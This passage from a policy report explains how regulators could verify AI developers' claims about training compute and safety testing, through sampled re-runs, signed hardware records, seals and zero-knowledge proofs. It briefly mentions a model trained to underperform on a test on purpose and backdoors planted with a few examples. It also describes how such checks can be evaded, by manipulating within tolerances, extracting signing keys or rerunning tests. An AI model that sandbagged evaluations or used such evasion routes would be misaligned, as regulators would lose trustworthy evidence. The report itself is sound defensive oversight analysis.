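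Another check relies on a model doing slightly better on text it has just been trained on than on similar text that is new to it. Choi and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2, an early language model, on almost 9 billion tokens and found that this effect peaked at the checkpoint immediately after the model was trained on the text. The effect also appeared in published models of up to a billion parameters, and was clearer in the larger ones. When run on 1% of the training data, the new checks took about 1.3% as much computation as the training itself. A verifier can therefore apply them to every segment and re-run only the suspicious ones.

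These checks exposed records that combined two different runs, contained invented checkpoints, or overstated how much data the developer had used. They did not reveal extra data that the developer never mentioned, since a verifier can't test a model on text the verifier doesn't have. Re-running a segment did reveal extra data. When Choi and colleagues secretly added 5% computer code to a segment, or 50% more of the same kind of text, the re-run ended measurably far from the recorded checkpoint. This result is more useful to a regulator checking compute, because a developer that understates its compute will usually have trained on more data than it admits.

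### How many segments to draw

Suppose that a fraction f of the segments are false, and that re-running a false segment always exposes it. One random draw misses the false segments with probability 1 − f, and k draws all miss them with probability (1 − f)^k. The chance of catching the developer is therefore

1 − (1 − f)^k.

The table applies this to a run in which 1% of the segments are false. The last column uses the earlier example of 8,192 chips running for 64 days, with its 750,000 steps divided into 7,500 segments of about 12 minutes each.

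| Segments drawn | Chance of detection | Time on the original cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 8.6% | under 2 hours |
| 179 | 83% | 37 hours |
| 299 | 95% | 61 hours |
| 2,760 | all but about 2^-40 | 24 days |

Nine draws are just enough for the 8.3% that deters the large European developer at the maximum fine. If the developer expects only a tenth of that fine, the regulator needs 179 draws, which would still occupy the cluster for only a day and a half. Meeting the cryptographic standard takes about 300 times as much computing as nine draws and more than a third of the time of the original run. (The formula allows the same segment to come up twice. If the regulator never repeats a draw, about 2,300 are enough.)

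If re-runs sometimes miss a false segment, the regulator needs to sample only slightly more segments. When a re-run exposes a false segment four times in five, sampling eleven segments gives about the same chance of catching one as sampling nine would if re-runs never missed.

The value of f matters far more, and the developer chooses it. Falsifying the token count throughout makes f almost 100%. Adding a small undisclosed dataset to one segment out of 7,500 makes it 0.013%, and 299 draws have only a 4% chance of including that segment. A developer could try to hide a lot of training in one segment, but the weights would change unusually much there, which is a reason to re-run the segments with the largest weight changes as well as a random sample. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their methods would miss a modest amount of extra data in a few segments. This hardly matters for checking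 a compute figure, but it is a serious problem if the extra data plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers, because a few examples may be enough to do so.

### Safety stages that the sample misses

Required safety work can be a tiny part of a run. Suppose a developer's framework requires a final round of training that teaches the model to refuse help with weapons, and this round takes 0.1% of the compute. If the developer skips it and invents the records, the records for seven or eight of the 7,500 segments will be false. Nine draws from the whole run would have a 0.9% chance of finding at least one of those segments, and 299 draws would have a 26% chance. The regulator would need almost 3,000 draws to reach 95%.

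A clean result from 299 draws would thus be good evidence about the compute figure but poor evidence about the safety training. The regulator should draw from each required stage separately. If the developer invented a whole stage, one draw from that stage is enough to catch it. If it invented half, five draws catch it 97% of the time. Because the safety training is a small stage, re-running five pieces of it takes very little compute.

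The regulator has to take the list of required stages from the law or the developer's published framework. If it took the list from the training records, a developer that skipped a stage could leave that stage out of the records, and there would be no false segment for re-running to catch.

Some stages, such as the biological-weapons test, don't change the weights. In that test, staff put questions to a finished model and score its answers. A regulator can check the record by putting the same questions to the same weights. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that repeated runs gave bit-for-bit identical results when the chip model, software, number format and division of work between chips stayed the same. The exceptions came from a few specific pieces of software. If the developer keeps that setup and its random seeds, the regulator can reasonably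 expect to reproduce the recorded answers word for word.

### Why identical runs give different numbers

Exact repetition is harder in training. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the order of an addition can change the result. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits might have to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds 1,000 and 4 first, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds 4 and 4 first, it gets 8, and then 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

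AI chips split long sums among thousands of small processors, and different chips combine the parts in different orders, so their results can differ. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes several other causes. Some chips multiply and add in one operation and round once, while others round twice. Some treat numbers extremely close to zero as zero. The same random seed also produces different random numbers on an Nvidia chip and an Apple one.

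The differences are tiny, but they accumulate because every step builds on the one before. Jia and colleagues compared them with the distance between two independently trained networks. The re-run of their smaller network was off by about 0.1% of that distance after one step, and by more than 95% after the full 78,000 steps. Someone who repeated a whole honest run would therefore end up with a model almost as different from the original as an unrelated one. Restarting from a recorded checkpoint keeps the errors small.

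The regulator still needs a tolerance, a limit below which it accepts a difference as rounding error. Jia and colleagues set it above the largest error in honest re-runs and below the distance between unrelated models. These two values are far apart when segments are short. Longer segments produce larger honest errors, so the regulator has to raise the tolerance, which gives a dishonest developer more room to cheat undetected.

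Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, measured how much manipulation the tolerance allows. They fine-tuned a language model with 4 billion parameters while pushing it towards chosen wrong answers as hard as they could without exceeding the tolerance. When they compared weights, as Jia and colleagues had done, none of the manipulations worked with checkpoints one step apart, 13% worked at 100 steps, and all of them worked at 2,000 steps.

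Their own method compares the gradients at the end of the segment, which are the adjustments that training would make next to the model's weights. They set the tolerance at three times the largest differences they recorded in honest training on ten kinds of chip from Nvidia and AMD. They set separate limits for small, medium and large differences so that a manipulation of a few weights couldn't be hidden in an average. No manipulation succeeded at any segment length. The method also caught every case in which they dropped a tenth of the data, reused old gradients, calculated with lower precision than declared or altered the input. These results are impressive, but they come from fine-tuning jobs, and the main tests checked about 25 million weights. Nobody has shown that the same limits would hold for a frontier model.

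Honest segments occasionally failed as well. When Su and colleagues set the tolerance on one configuration and used it on another, 0.055% of honest segments exceeded it on average, and 1.1% in the worst case. The chance of a false alarm grows with the number of segments the regulator draws. If errors are independent, a regulator that draws 299 segments would flag about 15% of honest developers at least once at the average rate, and 96% at the worst rate. With nine segments, it would flag 0.5% and 9%, respectively. Before accusing anyone, the regulator should repeat a failed segment on the type of chip the developer used, and measure the tolerance again for that setup.

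Su and colleagues account for false alarms in their deterrence condition, much as the earlier calculation for courts does. They consider a company that trains a model for a client and puts down a deposit, which it loses if a check fails. Checking 1% of the segments requires a deposit of about $2,436 for a small job, and checking 5% lowers this to $493. A regulator with low maximum fines can likewise partly compensate by re-running more segments. With segments of 2,000 steps, however, the system added 3.1% to the cost of computing when checking 1% of segments and 14.3% when checking 5%, partly because each of the five committee members did the checks.

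### What exact training costs

If training always produced exactly the same bits, a regulator would not need to allow for differences between the original run and the re-run. Donaghy and colleagues distinguish determinism, in which the same machine with the same software repeats its own results, from reproducibility, in which different types of chip also produce the same results. The two differ greatly in cost.

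Determinism is increasingly standard practice in industry, according to *DASH* (2026), although it can reduce training speed by up to 37.9%. The paper's better scheduling makes one of the slowest parts up to 1.28 times as fast. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) reports that adding numbers in a fixed order slows matrix multiplication, the main operation in AI models, by about 20%. It also reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek made the whole training system for its V4 model deterministic. For running finished models, the slowdown fell from about 61.5% to 34.35% between two versions of the same technique, according to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026).

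Developers have their own reasons to make their computations reproducible. Reproducibility makes faults easier to trace, and it helps with reinforcement learning, in which one program generates the model's answers and another trains the model on them. If the two programs calculate slightly different probabilities for the same answer, the model learns from the wrong signal. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) describes a way to make those probabilities identical to the last bit.

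Re-running samples could also ease a limitation that Choi and colleagues acknowledge. Their protocol does not cover reinforcement learning, because the model generates the training data during the run and the developer can't deposit them at the start. The developer could instead deposit each batch of answers as the model produces it, including rejected ones. With deterministic software, a regulator could then regenerate a sample of the answers from the nearest checkpoint. The regulator could check whether the model had really produced them, and would have a better basis for counting the compute used.

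Full reproducibility takes much more computing time. Donaghy and colleagues trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens so that anyone can repeat any step on an Nvidia chip, an Apple computer or an ordinary processor and get exactly the same result. They published the data, a fingerprint for every step and a checkpoint for every hundredth step. On their six machines, training was about five times slower than with standard optimised software. Calculating the fingerprints added six seconds per step, which cut this already reduced speed by more than a fifth. The team expects to remove nearly all of that delay by calculating the fingerprints on the chips themselves.

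A fivefold slowdown would stretch the 64-day run in the example to 320 days, and no developer would agree to that voluntarily. Donaghy and colleagues had to accept the slowdown because they wanted strangers with many kinds of hardware to be able to check the model. A regulator that can use the developer's own type of chip needs only determinism. Maintaining determinism takes continuous care, since one library that adds numbers in an unpredictable order can make the whole run impossible to reproduce exactly, and a routine software update can introduce such a library. If the results don't match exactly, the regulator can instead accept differences within a tolerance, which will be tight if the chips are the same.

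### Re-running on the developer's site

Shavit's version assumes that the verifier must never see the data, so the two sides have to build a cluster they both trust, cut it off from outside networks and limit its output to little more than whether the record passed. A domestic regulator with a duty of confidentiality does not need such a cluster. Its staff can work in the developer's data centre, on the same kind of hardware as the original run, and no copy of the weights has to leave the building.

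Officials who re-run samples can also read the training data. The re-run itself confirms that the developer trained on a certain file, but not what the file contains. An official who opened the file might notice that a collection labelled "public web text" consists of answers generated by another of the company's models, and the Commission would count the compute used to generate them. A zero-knowledge proof of the sampled steps would keep the text hidden, so officials would discover this only if someone had thought to test for it.

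In the EU, re-running samples on site might require the developer's consent, because the Commission has no power to enter a data centre for this purpose. Without that consent, the Commission could demand the records and re-run the samples on similar chips rented elsewhere.

If the re-run uses the developer's machines, the developer already has the expected answer, the next checkpoint, on file. Rigged software could wait 12 minutes and then return that checkpoint without calculating anything. The regulator's staff should at least install the software and start the job themselves. Choi and colleagues suggest a more elegant solution for verifiers with little hardware. The developer re-runs the chosen segment and saves checkpoints at closer intervals, the verifier picks one of the shorter pieces, and they repeat this until a piece is small enough for the verifier to run. In the example, a single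 step would take 64 rented chips about a quarter of an hour at the same efficiency. The developer would have to deposit fingerprints of the new checkpoints before each choice, and the regulator would have to check several pieces, because there might be only one false piece among them.

Storage may be the larger expense. A checkpoint of the 250-billion-parameter model, with the extra values needed to resume training, takes up roughly 3 terabytes, so 7,500 of them would fill more than 22 petabytes. Saving one every 1,000 steps would reduce this to about 2 petabytes but make each re-run ten times longer, so more rounding errors could accumulate. The regulator could avoid much of this trade-off by drawing segments every week during training. After each draw, the developer could delete most of that week's other checkpoints and keep only their fingerprints.

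### Early deposits and unrecorded runs

The draw is an effective check only if the developer deposits its records early enough. If the developer could write its records after the draw, it would need to get only the chosen segments right. If it could write them after training but before the draw, it would have months to construct a false history that ended at the real model. Shavit requires deposits at the start because a developer can't construct a false history leading to final weights that don't exist yet. The developer could train a second, smaller model as a decoy and deposit accurate records of that, but the last fingerprint would not match the model it released.

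The regulator should issue a dated receipt for each deposit, since a date written by the developer proves little. Su and colleagues use a blockchain for this, and choose which segments to re-run using a random number published only after the deposit. A government office can keep its own register instead, but the public random number is worth copying because it would help the regulator show a court that it hadn't singled out a company or gone looking for a segment likely to fail.

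An early deposit, combined with a re-run, can also show that staff ran the biological-weapons test before the release. Suppose the developer deposited a fingerprint of the full answers in February and released the model in March. If the released weights reproduce those answers exactly in September, somebody must have put the questions to that model by February. The developer can't have written the log after the deposit, and it could hardly have guessed thousands of words of output in advance. The regulator would still have to judge whether the questions were any good.

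Re-running segments can't reveal a run that the developer never recorded, because there are no segments to sample. Cloud invoices and a full account of the chips' hours are the main defence against undeclared runs, but re-runs can make that accounting more accurate. A developer might hide a second run by overstating how long the declared one took, for instance by claiming 14 seconds per step when each step took seven. If the regulator's staff repeat a segment on the same cluster and it finishes in half the recorded time, the developer has to explain how the chips were used for the rest of that time.

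Shavit's chip fingerprints would be a more direct check, since an unrecorded run would leave traces on the chips it used. The chips would need firmware that makes the fingerprints and that their owner can't switch off or alter. When Shavit wrote, companies had already bought hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the security features this requires.

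## Signed records from trusted hardware

Re-running a segment to check a record means paying for that computing twice. Trusted hardware instead produces evidence during the original computation. The developer runs its test or training job inside a protected area of a chip, and the chip signs a record of the inputs and outputs. Checking the signature later takes almost no computing.

### From a built-in key to a signed statement

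Engineers call the protected area a trusted execution environment. Chip makers developed it mainly for companies that rent machines and don't want the owner to read or change their work. Regulators would use it for its signatures.

Signed records depend on a private key inside the chip. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes a signing key that the company fuses into each AI chip during manufacture and that no software can read. When the chip's protected area starts, the hardware calculates a fingerprint of the software it is loading. That software then takes fingerprints of its own inputs and outputs, such as a model's weights and a test score. The chip combines these fingerprints into one statement and signs it with the key.

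The regulator first checks the signature against the chip maker's public records to confirm that the statement came from a genuine chip. It then compares the software's fingerprint with a list of approved programs. Someone must have read each approved program, because a fingerprint doesn't show what the code does, but one reading is enough for every later statement with the same fingerprint.

AI models usually need an ordinary processor as well as AI chips, so both must provide signed evidence, and the connection between them must be encrypted. NVIDIA runs a service that checks both sets of evidence against reference values. The developer releases the key that decrypts its weights only after this check. The regulator then has to trust the companies that made the chips, rather than the developer's word for the result.

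### One evaluation, from weights to score

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a complete procedure for a signed test. If the developer in the opening example used it for the automated part of its biological-weapons test, the steps would be:

1. The auditor and the regulator agree on the test's code and questions.
2. A protected area starts from a published software image and creates a new pair of encryption keys. The chip signs a statement linking the public key to that image.
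3. The developer checks the statement and encrypts its weights so that only this protected area can open them. The auditor does the same with the code and questions, so the developer can't train the model on them.
4. The software decrypts both and takes their fingerprints. It then runs the test in a separate compartment, where faulty or malicious test code can't interfere with the measurements.
5. The chip signs a statement that ties the score to the fingerprints of the model and the test, and the software publishes it in a public log.

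If nobody ran the test, the developer has no such statement to show. If somebody changes the score afterwards, the signature no longer matches.

Schnabl and colleagues tried this on Amazon's cloud with a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. They used 500 questions from each of three standard tests, covering general knowledge, summarising and toxic replies. The model answered 51.4% of the knowledge questions correctly inside the protected area and 52.6% outside it, which they attributed to randomness in how the model picks its words. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 inside and $2.61 outside, so protection roughly doubled the price. The same amount of text cost $0.12 on an AI chip without protection, so most of the expense came from running the prototype on ordinary processors.

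An earlier system signed training runs as well as tests. In *Laminator*, Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024) trained six small models on an Intel processor to predict incomes from census records, ages from photographs, and whether film reviews were positive. The largest had 14.7 million parameters, compared with 250 billion in the earlier example. Fingerprinting and signing added at most 0.32% to the training time and 0.35% to the time for an accuracy test. The longest run took 59 hours, and the signed record added about an eighth of a second. These percentages exclude any slowdown from running inside the protected area.

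Duddu and colleagues also show how to link signed statements. The training statement contains fingerprints of the data, the settings and the finished weights, and the test statement contains fingerprints of the weights and the test questions. If the fingerprints of the weights match, a regulator can connect the test score to the data used to train the model. As with re-running, the chain of statements has to go back to random starting weights.

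### Current costs on AI chips

*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) moved the method to an H100 paired with an Intel processor. A general-knowledge test of Llama 3.1 8B took 7.93 minutes with the signed record and 7.73 without it.

Training data are harder to protect because they often don't fit into the protected memory. A developer could let the software fingerprint a file on disk and then replace the file before training. To prevent this, Chantasantitam and colleagues fingerprint each record, together with its position in the dataset, as the software reads it. They combine the fingerprints so that the total doesn't depend on the order in which training draws the records. Training the smallest version of GPT-2 this way took 5.6% longer. They used a single AI chip and left training on several machines to later work.

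Frontier training needs thousands of linked chips, and protecting the training requires encrypting the traffic between them. This used to make training much slower. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025) reports that a training step took on average 8.68 times as long on four protected chips as on unprotected ones.

By June 2026 the slowdown was much smaller. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, trained models on a server with eight B200 chips, changing only whether the protection was on. With it on, a model with 41 billion parameters took 15.8 seconds per step instead of 13.95, or 13% longer. A second model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, took 11% longer. In an 8-bit number format the slowdown rose to 24%. The protection didn't slow the chips' calculations;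 the extra time went into encrypted communication. Running finished models was only 1% to 3% slower with the right settings, but 30% to 40% slower with some common software at its default settings. The 2025 experiment used different models and software, so better protection may not explain all of the improvement.

A slowdown of 10% to 13% would add six to eight days to the 64-day run in the earlier example. Nobody can yet promise that a whole cluster would slow down by only that much. With protection on, B200 chips in different servers have to exchange data through the ordinary processors instead of directly over the network, and Asad and Grunseid did not measure how much time this takes. NVIDIA says its newer Vera Rubin system extends protection to a rack of 72 AI chips, up from eight. That is still less than a hundredth of the cluster in the example.

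Evaluations need far fewer chips. The weights of the 250-billion-parameter model take up about 500 gigabytes in the usual 16-bit format, so they fit on eight B200s, which together have almost 1,500 gigabytes of usable memory. A regulator could therefore reasonably ask for signed test results now and wait to ask for signed records of frontier training runs until someone has shown that signing works at that scale.

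### Matching the tested model to the one in use

To rule out model substitution, the fingerprint of the weights in the test must match the fingerprint of the weights that answer customers' questions.

In the design by Schnabl and colleagues, the model that serves customers also runs in a protected area. The software takes the fingerprint of the weights as it loads them and shuts down if they differ from those in the signed test. Each answer comes with a signed statement that links it to the customer's question, the weights and the test score. Officials should check these statements through ordinary customer accounts, because a developer could otherwise serve the tested model to the regulator and a different one to everybody else.

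Signing every answer separately can be slow. Chantasantitam and colleagues found that a single question to Llama 3.1 8B took 43 seconds instead of 15, mainly because the software first had to fingerprint the weights. A series of 50 questions took 256 seconds instead of 227, since one fingerprint was enough for all of them. A busy service that keeps its model loaded would spread this delay over many more questions.

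According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Google and Amazon both offer protected machines, but neither yet offers protected execution to customers who use AI models through Google's Vertex AI or Amazon's Bedrock.

The European Commission could check which model a developer is serving without a signed record from the serving machines. Its evaluators could use the access they may request to take the fingerprint of the weights on those machines and compare it with the one in the signed test. They would have to choose the machines and the time themselves, and repeat the check occasionally, since the developer could change the model the next day.

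Honest developers will often fail a check that requires an exact match, because they compress models to make them cheaper to run and retrain them to fix faults, and either change gives a new fingerprint. Schnabl and colleagues compress the model inside a protected area, which produces a signed link between the old weights and the new. The link proves where the compressed model came from, but the two models may behave differently. In their experiment, the full model answered 58.9% of the knowledge questions correctly and the compressed one 51.4%, though a difference in how much text each could take in may explain part of the gap. When a safety test is required, a regulator should insist on a result for the version in use.

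Comparing weights also can't show whether the developer removed a filter after the test. The signed statement should therefore cover the filters, the model's standing instructions and the tools it can use, and the regulator should compare those too.

### Poor tests and missing work

A valid signature doesn't show that a test is useful. Duddu and colleagues point out that a signed statement can confirm that a developer used a privacy-protecting training method, but not that the developer programmed it correctly. Similarly, a signed record of a model's answers to twenty easy biology questions would be valid but reveal very little about whether the model could help someone build weapons. The developer might also have trained the model to do badly on the test on purpose. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* calls making tests robust against this a very difficult open problem.

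A developer could also repeat an honest test until it gets the score it wants. Suppose random variation gives a dangerous model a 10% chance of scoring below the limit on each run. In 50 runs, the developer would have a 99.5% chance of getting at least one such score, with a valid signature, and could discard the rest. The regulator can prevent this by fixing the settings and the random seed beforehand and requiring deterministic software, so that every run gives the same answers.

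A regulator needs evidence from outside the developer to confirm when a test was run. Chantasantitam and colleagues include a "challenge" in the signed statement, a value that shows the statement is fresh. If the regulator published a new random number every morning and required the statement to contain it, the developer could not have produced the statement before that day. The regulator's dated receipt would show the latest day the developer could have produced it. These two dates would make a test very hard to backdate.

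Some tests also depend on the people who carry them out. In a biological-weapons test, specialists may spend days trying to get useful help from the model. A protected machine can sign the transcript of their questions, but an auditor still has to judge whether the specialists were skilled and had enough time.

A signed statement covers only the work that went through the protected area. Work on other machines would show up only in a full account of the developer's chip-hours.

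### Chips that sign their usage totals

Such an account would be much harder to falsify if each chip kept a signed total of its own work. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) collects ideas for this from a 2024 workshop of specialists in hardware security, machine learning and policy. Chips could report how much computing a training run used and which other chips they were connected to. The components under discussion include secure meters, protected memory, and counters that can only go up.

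A signed total would expose the earlier false report of 0.95 × 10^25 FLOP for the run on 8,192 chips. If every chip signed a weekly count of its operations, the counts would add up to at least 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, almost twice the reported figure. The total could be considerably higher, because a simple meter would include operations that chips repeat to save memory, and the Commission leaves those out. A regulator should therefore treat the signed total as an upper limit and use the job records to find out which operations belong to which model.

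*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes a much more ambitious design, which would put a second processor in a sealed case with each AI chip to monitor all data entering and leaving the chip. These processors would combine their figures and sign a claim such as "this model was trained with less than X total FLOP", without revealing the exact number. If anyone tried to open the case, a separate circuit would erase the signing key and might also permanently disable the AI chip. The processor could also stop the chip from working if the owner didn't install a security update every few months.

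Much of this is for states that distrust each other. A domestic regulator can read the exact total, so a plain counter with a signature would probably be enough. That would still require changes to the chips, and for years developers would keep using chips they already own.

The nearest existing product is NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence, software that shows operators how busy their AI chips are at each site and warns them of unusual power use or temperatures. The operator installs and manages it, and NVIDIA describes it as optional and unable to change how the chips work. A cloud company could use these readings to check how many hours a customer used the company's chips, but a developer with its own data centre could leave some machines out of the monitoring.

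| Evidence | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Signed test of a model on one server | Works on chips now on sale |
| Signed training on one server | Protection works on eight chips, at 11% to 24% more time; the signed record itself has been tried on one |
| Protection across a rack of 72 chips | Part of a new system from NVIDIA |
| Signed training on thousands of chips | No published demonstration among these studies |
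| Signed answers from Google's and Amazon's model services | Protected machines exist, but the services don't offer this |
| Usage totals signed by each chip | Proposal that needs new chip features |
| Sealed case that erases the key | Proposal that needs new hardware |

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists signed evaluations and compute totals among the things that trusted hardware could show a regulator, but it concludes that AI chips need more research and development before governments can rely on them for this.

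### The developer owns the machines

The main reason for caution is that the party under suspicion may have the chips in its own building. Current designs aim to keep out an owner who controls all the other software on the machine, but an owner can also open the case, attach instruments to the memory or swap one chip for another. Researchers demonstrated physical attacks on these designs in 2025. Chantasantitam and colleagues exclude such attacks from their security analysis, and Asad and Grunseid measured only speed.

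Someone who extracted a signing key could sign any score for any model, and the regulator could not tell the forgery from a genuine statement. A mathematical proof that the signing procedure is secure would not help, because it holds only while the key is secret.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on hardware from different makers, so that a forger would have to defeat all of them. But a flaw in any one of the designs could then expose the developer's weights. Regulators should also refuse signed statements from chips whose software has a known weakness, which they can recognize because each statement includes the software version.

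These measures may be too weak for a treaty, since a government could have a national laboratory tamper with the chips and could keep inspectors out. A company has fewer specialists, and its own government can send officials to inspect the building.

### Seals, inspections and prosecution

Inspections are more likely to catch a developer that has to alter many machines, but faking a safety test requires altering only one. If the regulator accepted signatures from any of the 1,024 servers in the 8,192-chip cluster, an inspector who opened five at random would have a 0.5% chance of finding the altered one.

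The regulator should therefore accept signed tests only from a few registered servers. It could put numbered seals on their cases, keep them in a locked room with a camera, and check all of them on every visit. It could also buy the servers itself and install them on the developer's premises. The developer would then be like an ordinary cloud customer, and the protected area would keep the developer's weights hidden from the regulator's staff. Officials who controlled the server could also watch the test without any signature, but with signatures they wouldn't have to attend every test of every new version, which would considerably help an office with a few dozen staff.

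Usage totals are different, because a developer has to alter many chips to change the sum by much. Reducing 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP to 0.95 × 10^25 means removing 47% of it. The developer could make every chip understate its work by that share, or make 47% of the chips report nothing. If it chose the second method and altered whole servers, an inspector who opened five servers at random would have a 96% chance of picking at least one altered server. Even if the inspector recognised tampering only half the time, the chance of detection would be 74%, far above the 8.3% that deters the large European developer at the maximum fine.

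Seals are less practical on a training cluster. At the failure rate mentioned earlier for 100,000 chips, some hardware in a cluster of 8,192 would fail about every six hours, or roughly 250 times in 64 days. Technicians would keep breaking seals to make repairs, and an inspector could hardly tell an honest repair from a dishonest one. The regulator would do better to leave most of the machines unsealed, require a log of repairs, and compare the log with the servers chosen for inspection. A case that destroys its key whenever it detects interference would cause similar trouble, since each false alarm could cost the developer an expensive chip.

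The visits must be unannounced, or the developer could put the original parts back beforehand. The European Commission has no power to make such visits, but it could offer to request fewer documents from developers that provide signed records and consent to unannounced visits. A developer that refused would face the ordinary requests. If the chips belong to a cloud company, tampering also requires help from that company's staff, which makes it riskier unless the two firms share an interest in the result.

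Criminal liability would deter the people who do the tampering. Lawmakers would probably have to create a personal offence of altering a registered chip or breaking an official seal without reporting it. Tampering would be easier to prove than most false statements about training, because a manager can say that a framework was ambiguous or that a compute estimate was made in good faith, but would struggle to explain instruments attached to a sealed server.

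The threat of prison would also make it harder to recruit the skilled technicians needed to extract a key or modify hundreds of servers, since each would be taking that risk for the company's gain. As with a skipped test, each extra person who knows makes a report more likely, and a prosecutor could raise the chance further by offering leniency to the first person to come forward.

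## Zero-knowledge proofs for a compute threshold

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a claim is true without revealing anything else. It relies on mathematics rather than on trusted hardware, whose signatures prove nothing once somebody has extracted the chip's key. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) suggests such proofs for companies regulated under the EU AI Act.

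Proofs of training have so far required far too much computation to be practical for large models. In their June 2026 proposal, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that a different design would make them practical, and they say it could immediately be used to check compute thresholds like the EU's. The developer would prove only randomly chosen parts of the training run and link them to a record from an outside device.

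### How the design works

The design depends on a kind of fingerprint called a Merkle root. Software cuts the data into pieces, takes a fingerprint of each, and combines the fingerprints in pairs until only one remains. The developer can later reveal a single piece, and about 30 intermediate fingerprints are enough to show that it belongs to a set of a billion. The steps are:

1. Before training, the developer publishes a fingerprint that covers the dataset, the initial weights and a private specification of the model and training procedure. It also commits to a ceiling, for example 10^25 FLOP.
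2. The regulator picks random examples from the dataset. The developer trains on them for one step and proves that it followed the specification, which connects the specification to work on real chips.
3. During training, the chips take fingerprints of six sets of intermediate results per layer at every step. The developer publishes these in a chain in which each link depends on the one before.
4. A device on the network between the servers takes fingerprints of the messages that pass.
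5. When training ends, the regulator signs the last link, which freezes the chain. It then reveals a random number that it chose and sealed before training. This number determines which steps, layers and individual results the developer must prove.
6. The developer reloads the weights for each chosen step, repeats the calculation and feeds the numbers into a proof program. The program compares them with the fingerprints, checks the arithmetic, and produces a proof that reveals none of the numbers.

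Each proof also includes a running total of FLOP, which the program calculates from the private specification. If the total exceeds the ceiling, the developer can't produce a valid proof. The regulator receives a file of about 200 kilobytes, which a laptop can check in milliseconds.

The device in step 4 is the independent witness. It could be either a passive network tap that the regulator owns and installs or a network card that signs what it observes. The card would work in existing clusters but is easier than the tap to defeat by tampering with its software or supply chain.

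Checking the arithmetic is the hardest part. Training consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. If the arithmetic were exact, a checker could test whether A × B = C by picking a random column of numbers r and comparing A(Br) with Cr, which takes much less work than repeating the multiplication. But AI chips round as they go, and rounding affects A(Br) and Cr differently, so honest results would fail this test. The design instead recomputes 4,605 randomly chosen entries in most of the tables it checks. If 1% of the entries in a table are wrong, the chance of missing them all is 0.99^4,605, or about 10^-20.

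### Estimated costs and gaps

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate the cost for a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B, assuming a training budget of $100 million.

| Item | Cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Making training exactly repeatable | $1.6–8.2 million | Slowdown measured on a 7-billion-parameter model on eight chips |
| Taking fingerprints during training | $0.5–1.5 million | Estimate for software that still needs optimising |
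| Storing the weights of the last 100 steps | About $50,000 a year | Estimate |
| Proofs for a broad mix of random checks | About $326,000 | Estimate |
| Total | $2–10 million, or about 2–10% | |

These figures are for a system that nobody has built. The $326,000 would pay for both 10,600 checks of single operations or groups of layers and only ten proofs of a whole training step. Each proof of a whole step would occupy 1,024 chips for about seven hours and cost $14,000. The paper's security analysis is based on 1,000 sampled steps. With that many, a developer that had altered 1% of its steps would escape detection only about once in 23,000 attempts. Proving all 1,000 steps in full would cost $14 million, more than all the other costs combined.

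Even then, if a developer altered one step out of 750,000, the chance of that step being sampled would be only 0.13%. The design therefore doesn't provide the one-in-a-trillion chance of error that people associate with cryptography, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call it "detection-grade".

A lie about compute is much easier to catch, because the developer must have used a larger model, more data or more steps than it declared. A larger model has weights of the wrong shape or too many layers, and extra steps produce extra messages on the network. If the developer trained on undeclared data, some batches will contain text that isn't in the dataset it committed to. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that checking only the threshold would cost $15,000 to $25,000.

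In the earlier example, a developer trained on 12 trillion tokens and reported 6.3 trillion. If it had committed to a dataset of 6.3 trillion tokens, 47.5% of its batches would be undeclared. Opening one random batch would be more than enough to deter the large European developer at the maximum fine. Opening three would expose the lie 86% of the time, which is enough to deter it even at a tenth of that fine.

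The design covers only dense pre-training, in which the model uses all its parameters for every token. It doesn't yet cover:

- mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token and choose them while running
- reinforcement learning
- training spread over several data centres
- traffic between chips inside the same server, which the network device can't see

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think these can be added to the base design without starting again. But some of the largest models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, already use a mixture of experts. The Commission also counts the compute used for reinforcement learning and for generating private synthetic data towards the threshold, so the base design, even once finished, would prove only part of the legally relevant total.

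They expect a deployable proof of concept in about 36 months, or mid-2029, and list 13 open problems. The riskiest is proving the backward half of training, in which the software works out how to adjust the weights. Nobody has proved this step in zero knowledge for a full language model in the number formats that chips use. They would accept a million-parameter model as a first success, but a fundamental obstacle would force them to redesign the protocol. Honest developers could also fail a check because chips occasionally miscalculate without warning, perhaps 100 to 1,000 times in a run of this size.

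### Earlier proofs and the results of late 2026

The best-known earlier system is Kaizen, presented in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) and tested on an image-recognition network with 10 million parameters. Kaizen proves every training step and folds each new proof into the previous one, so the final proof doesn't grow with the length of the run. The proof was 1.36 megabytes and took about a tenth of a second to check, but producing it took 22 minutes per step. At that speed, proving 750,000 steps would take 31 years, and the model in the earlier example is 25,000 times larger than the one Kaizen was tested on.

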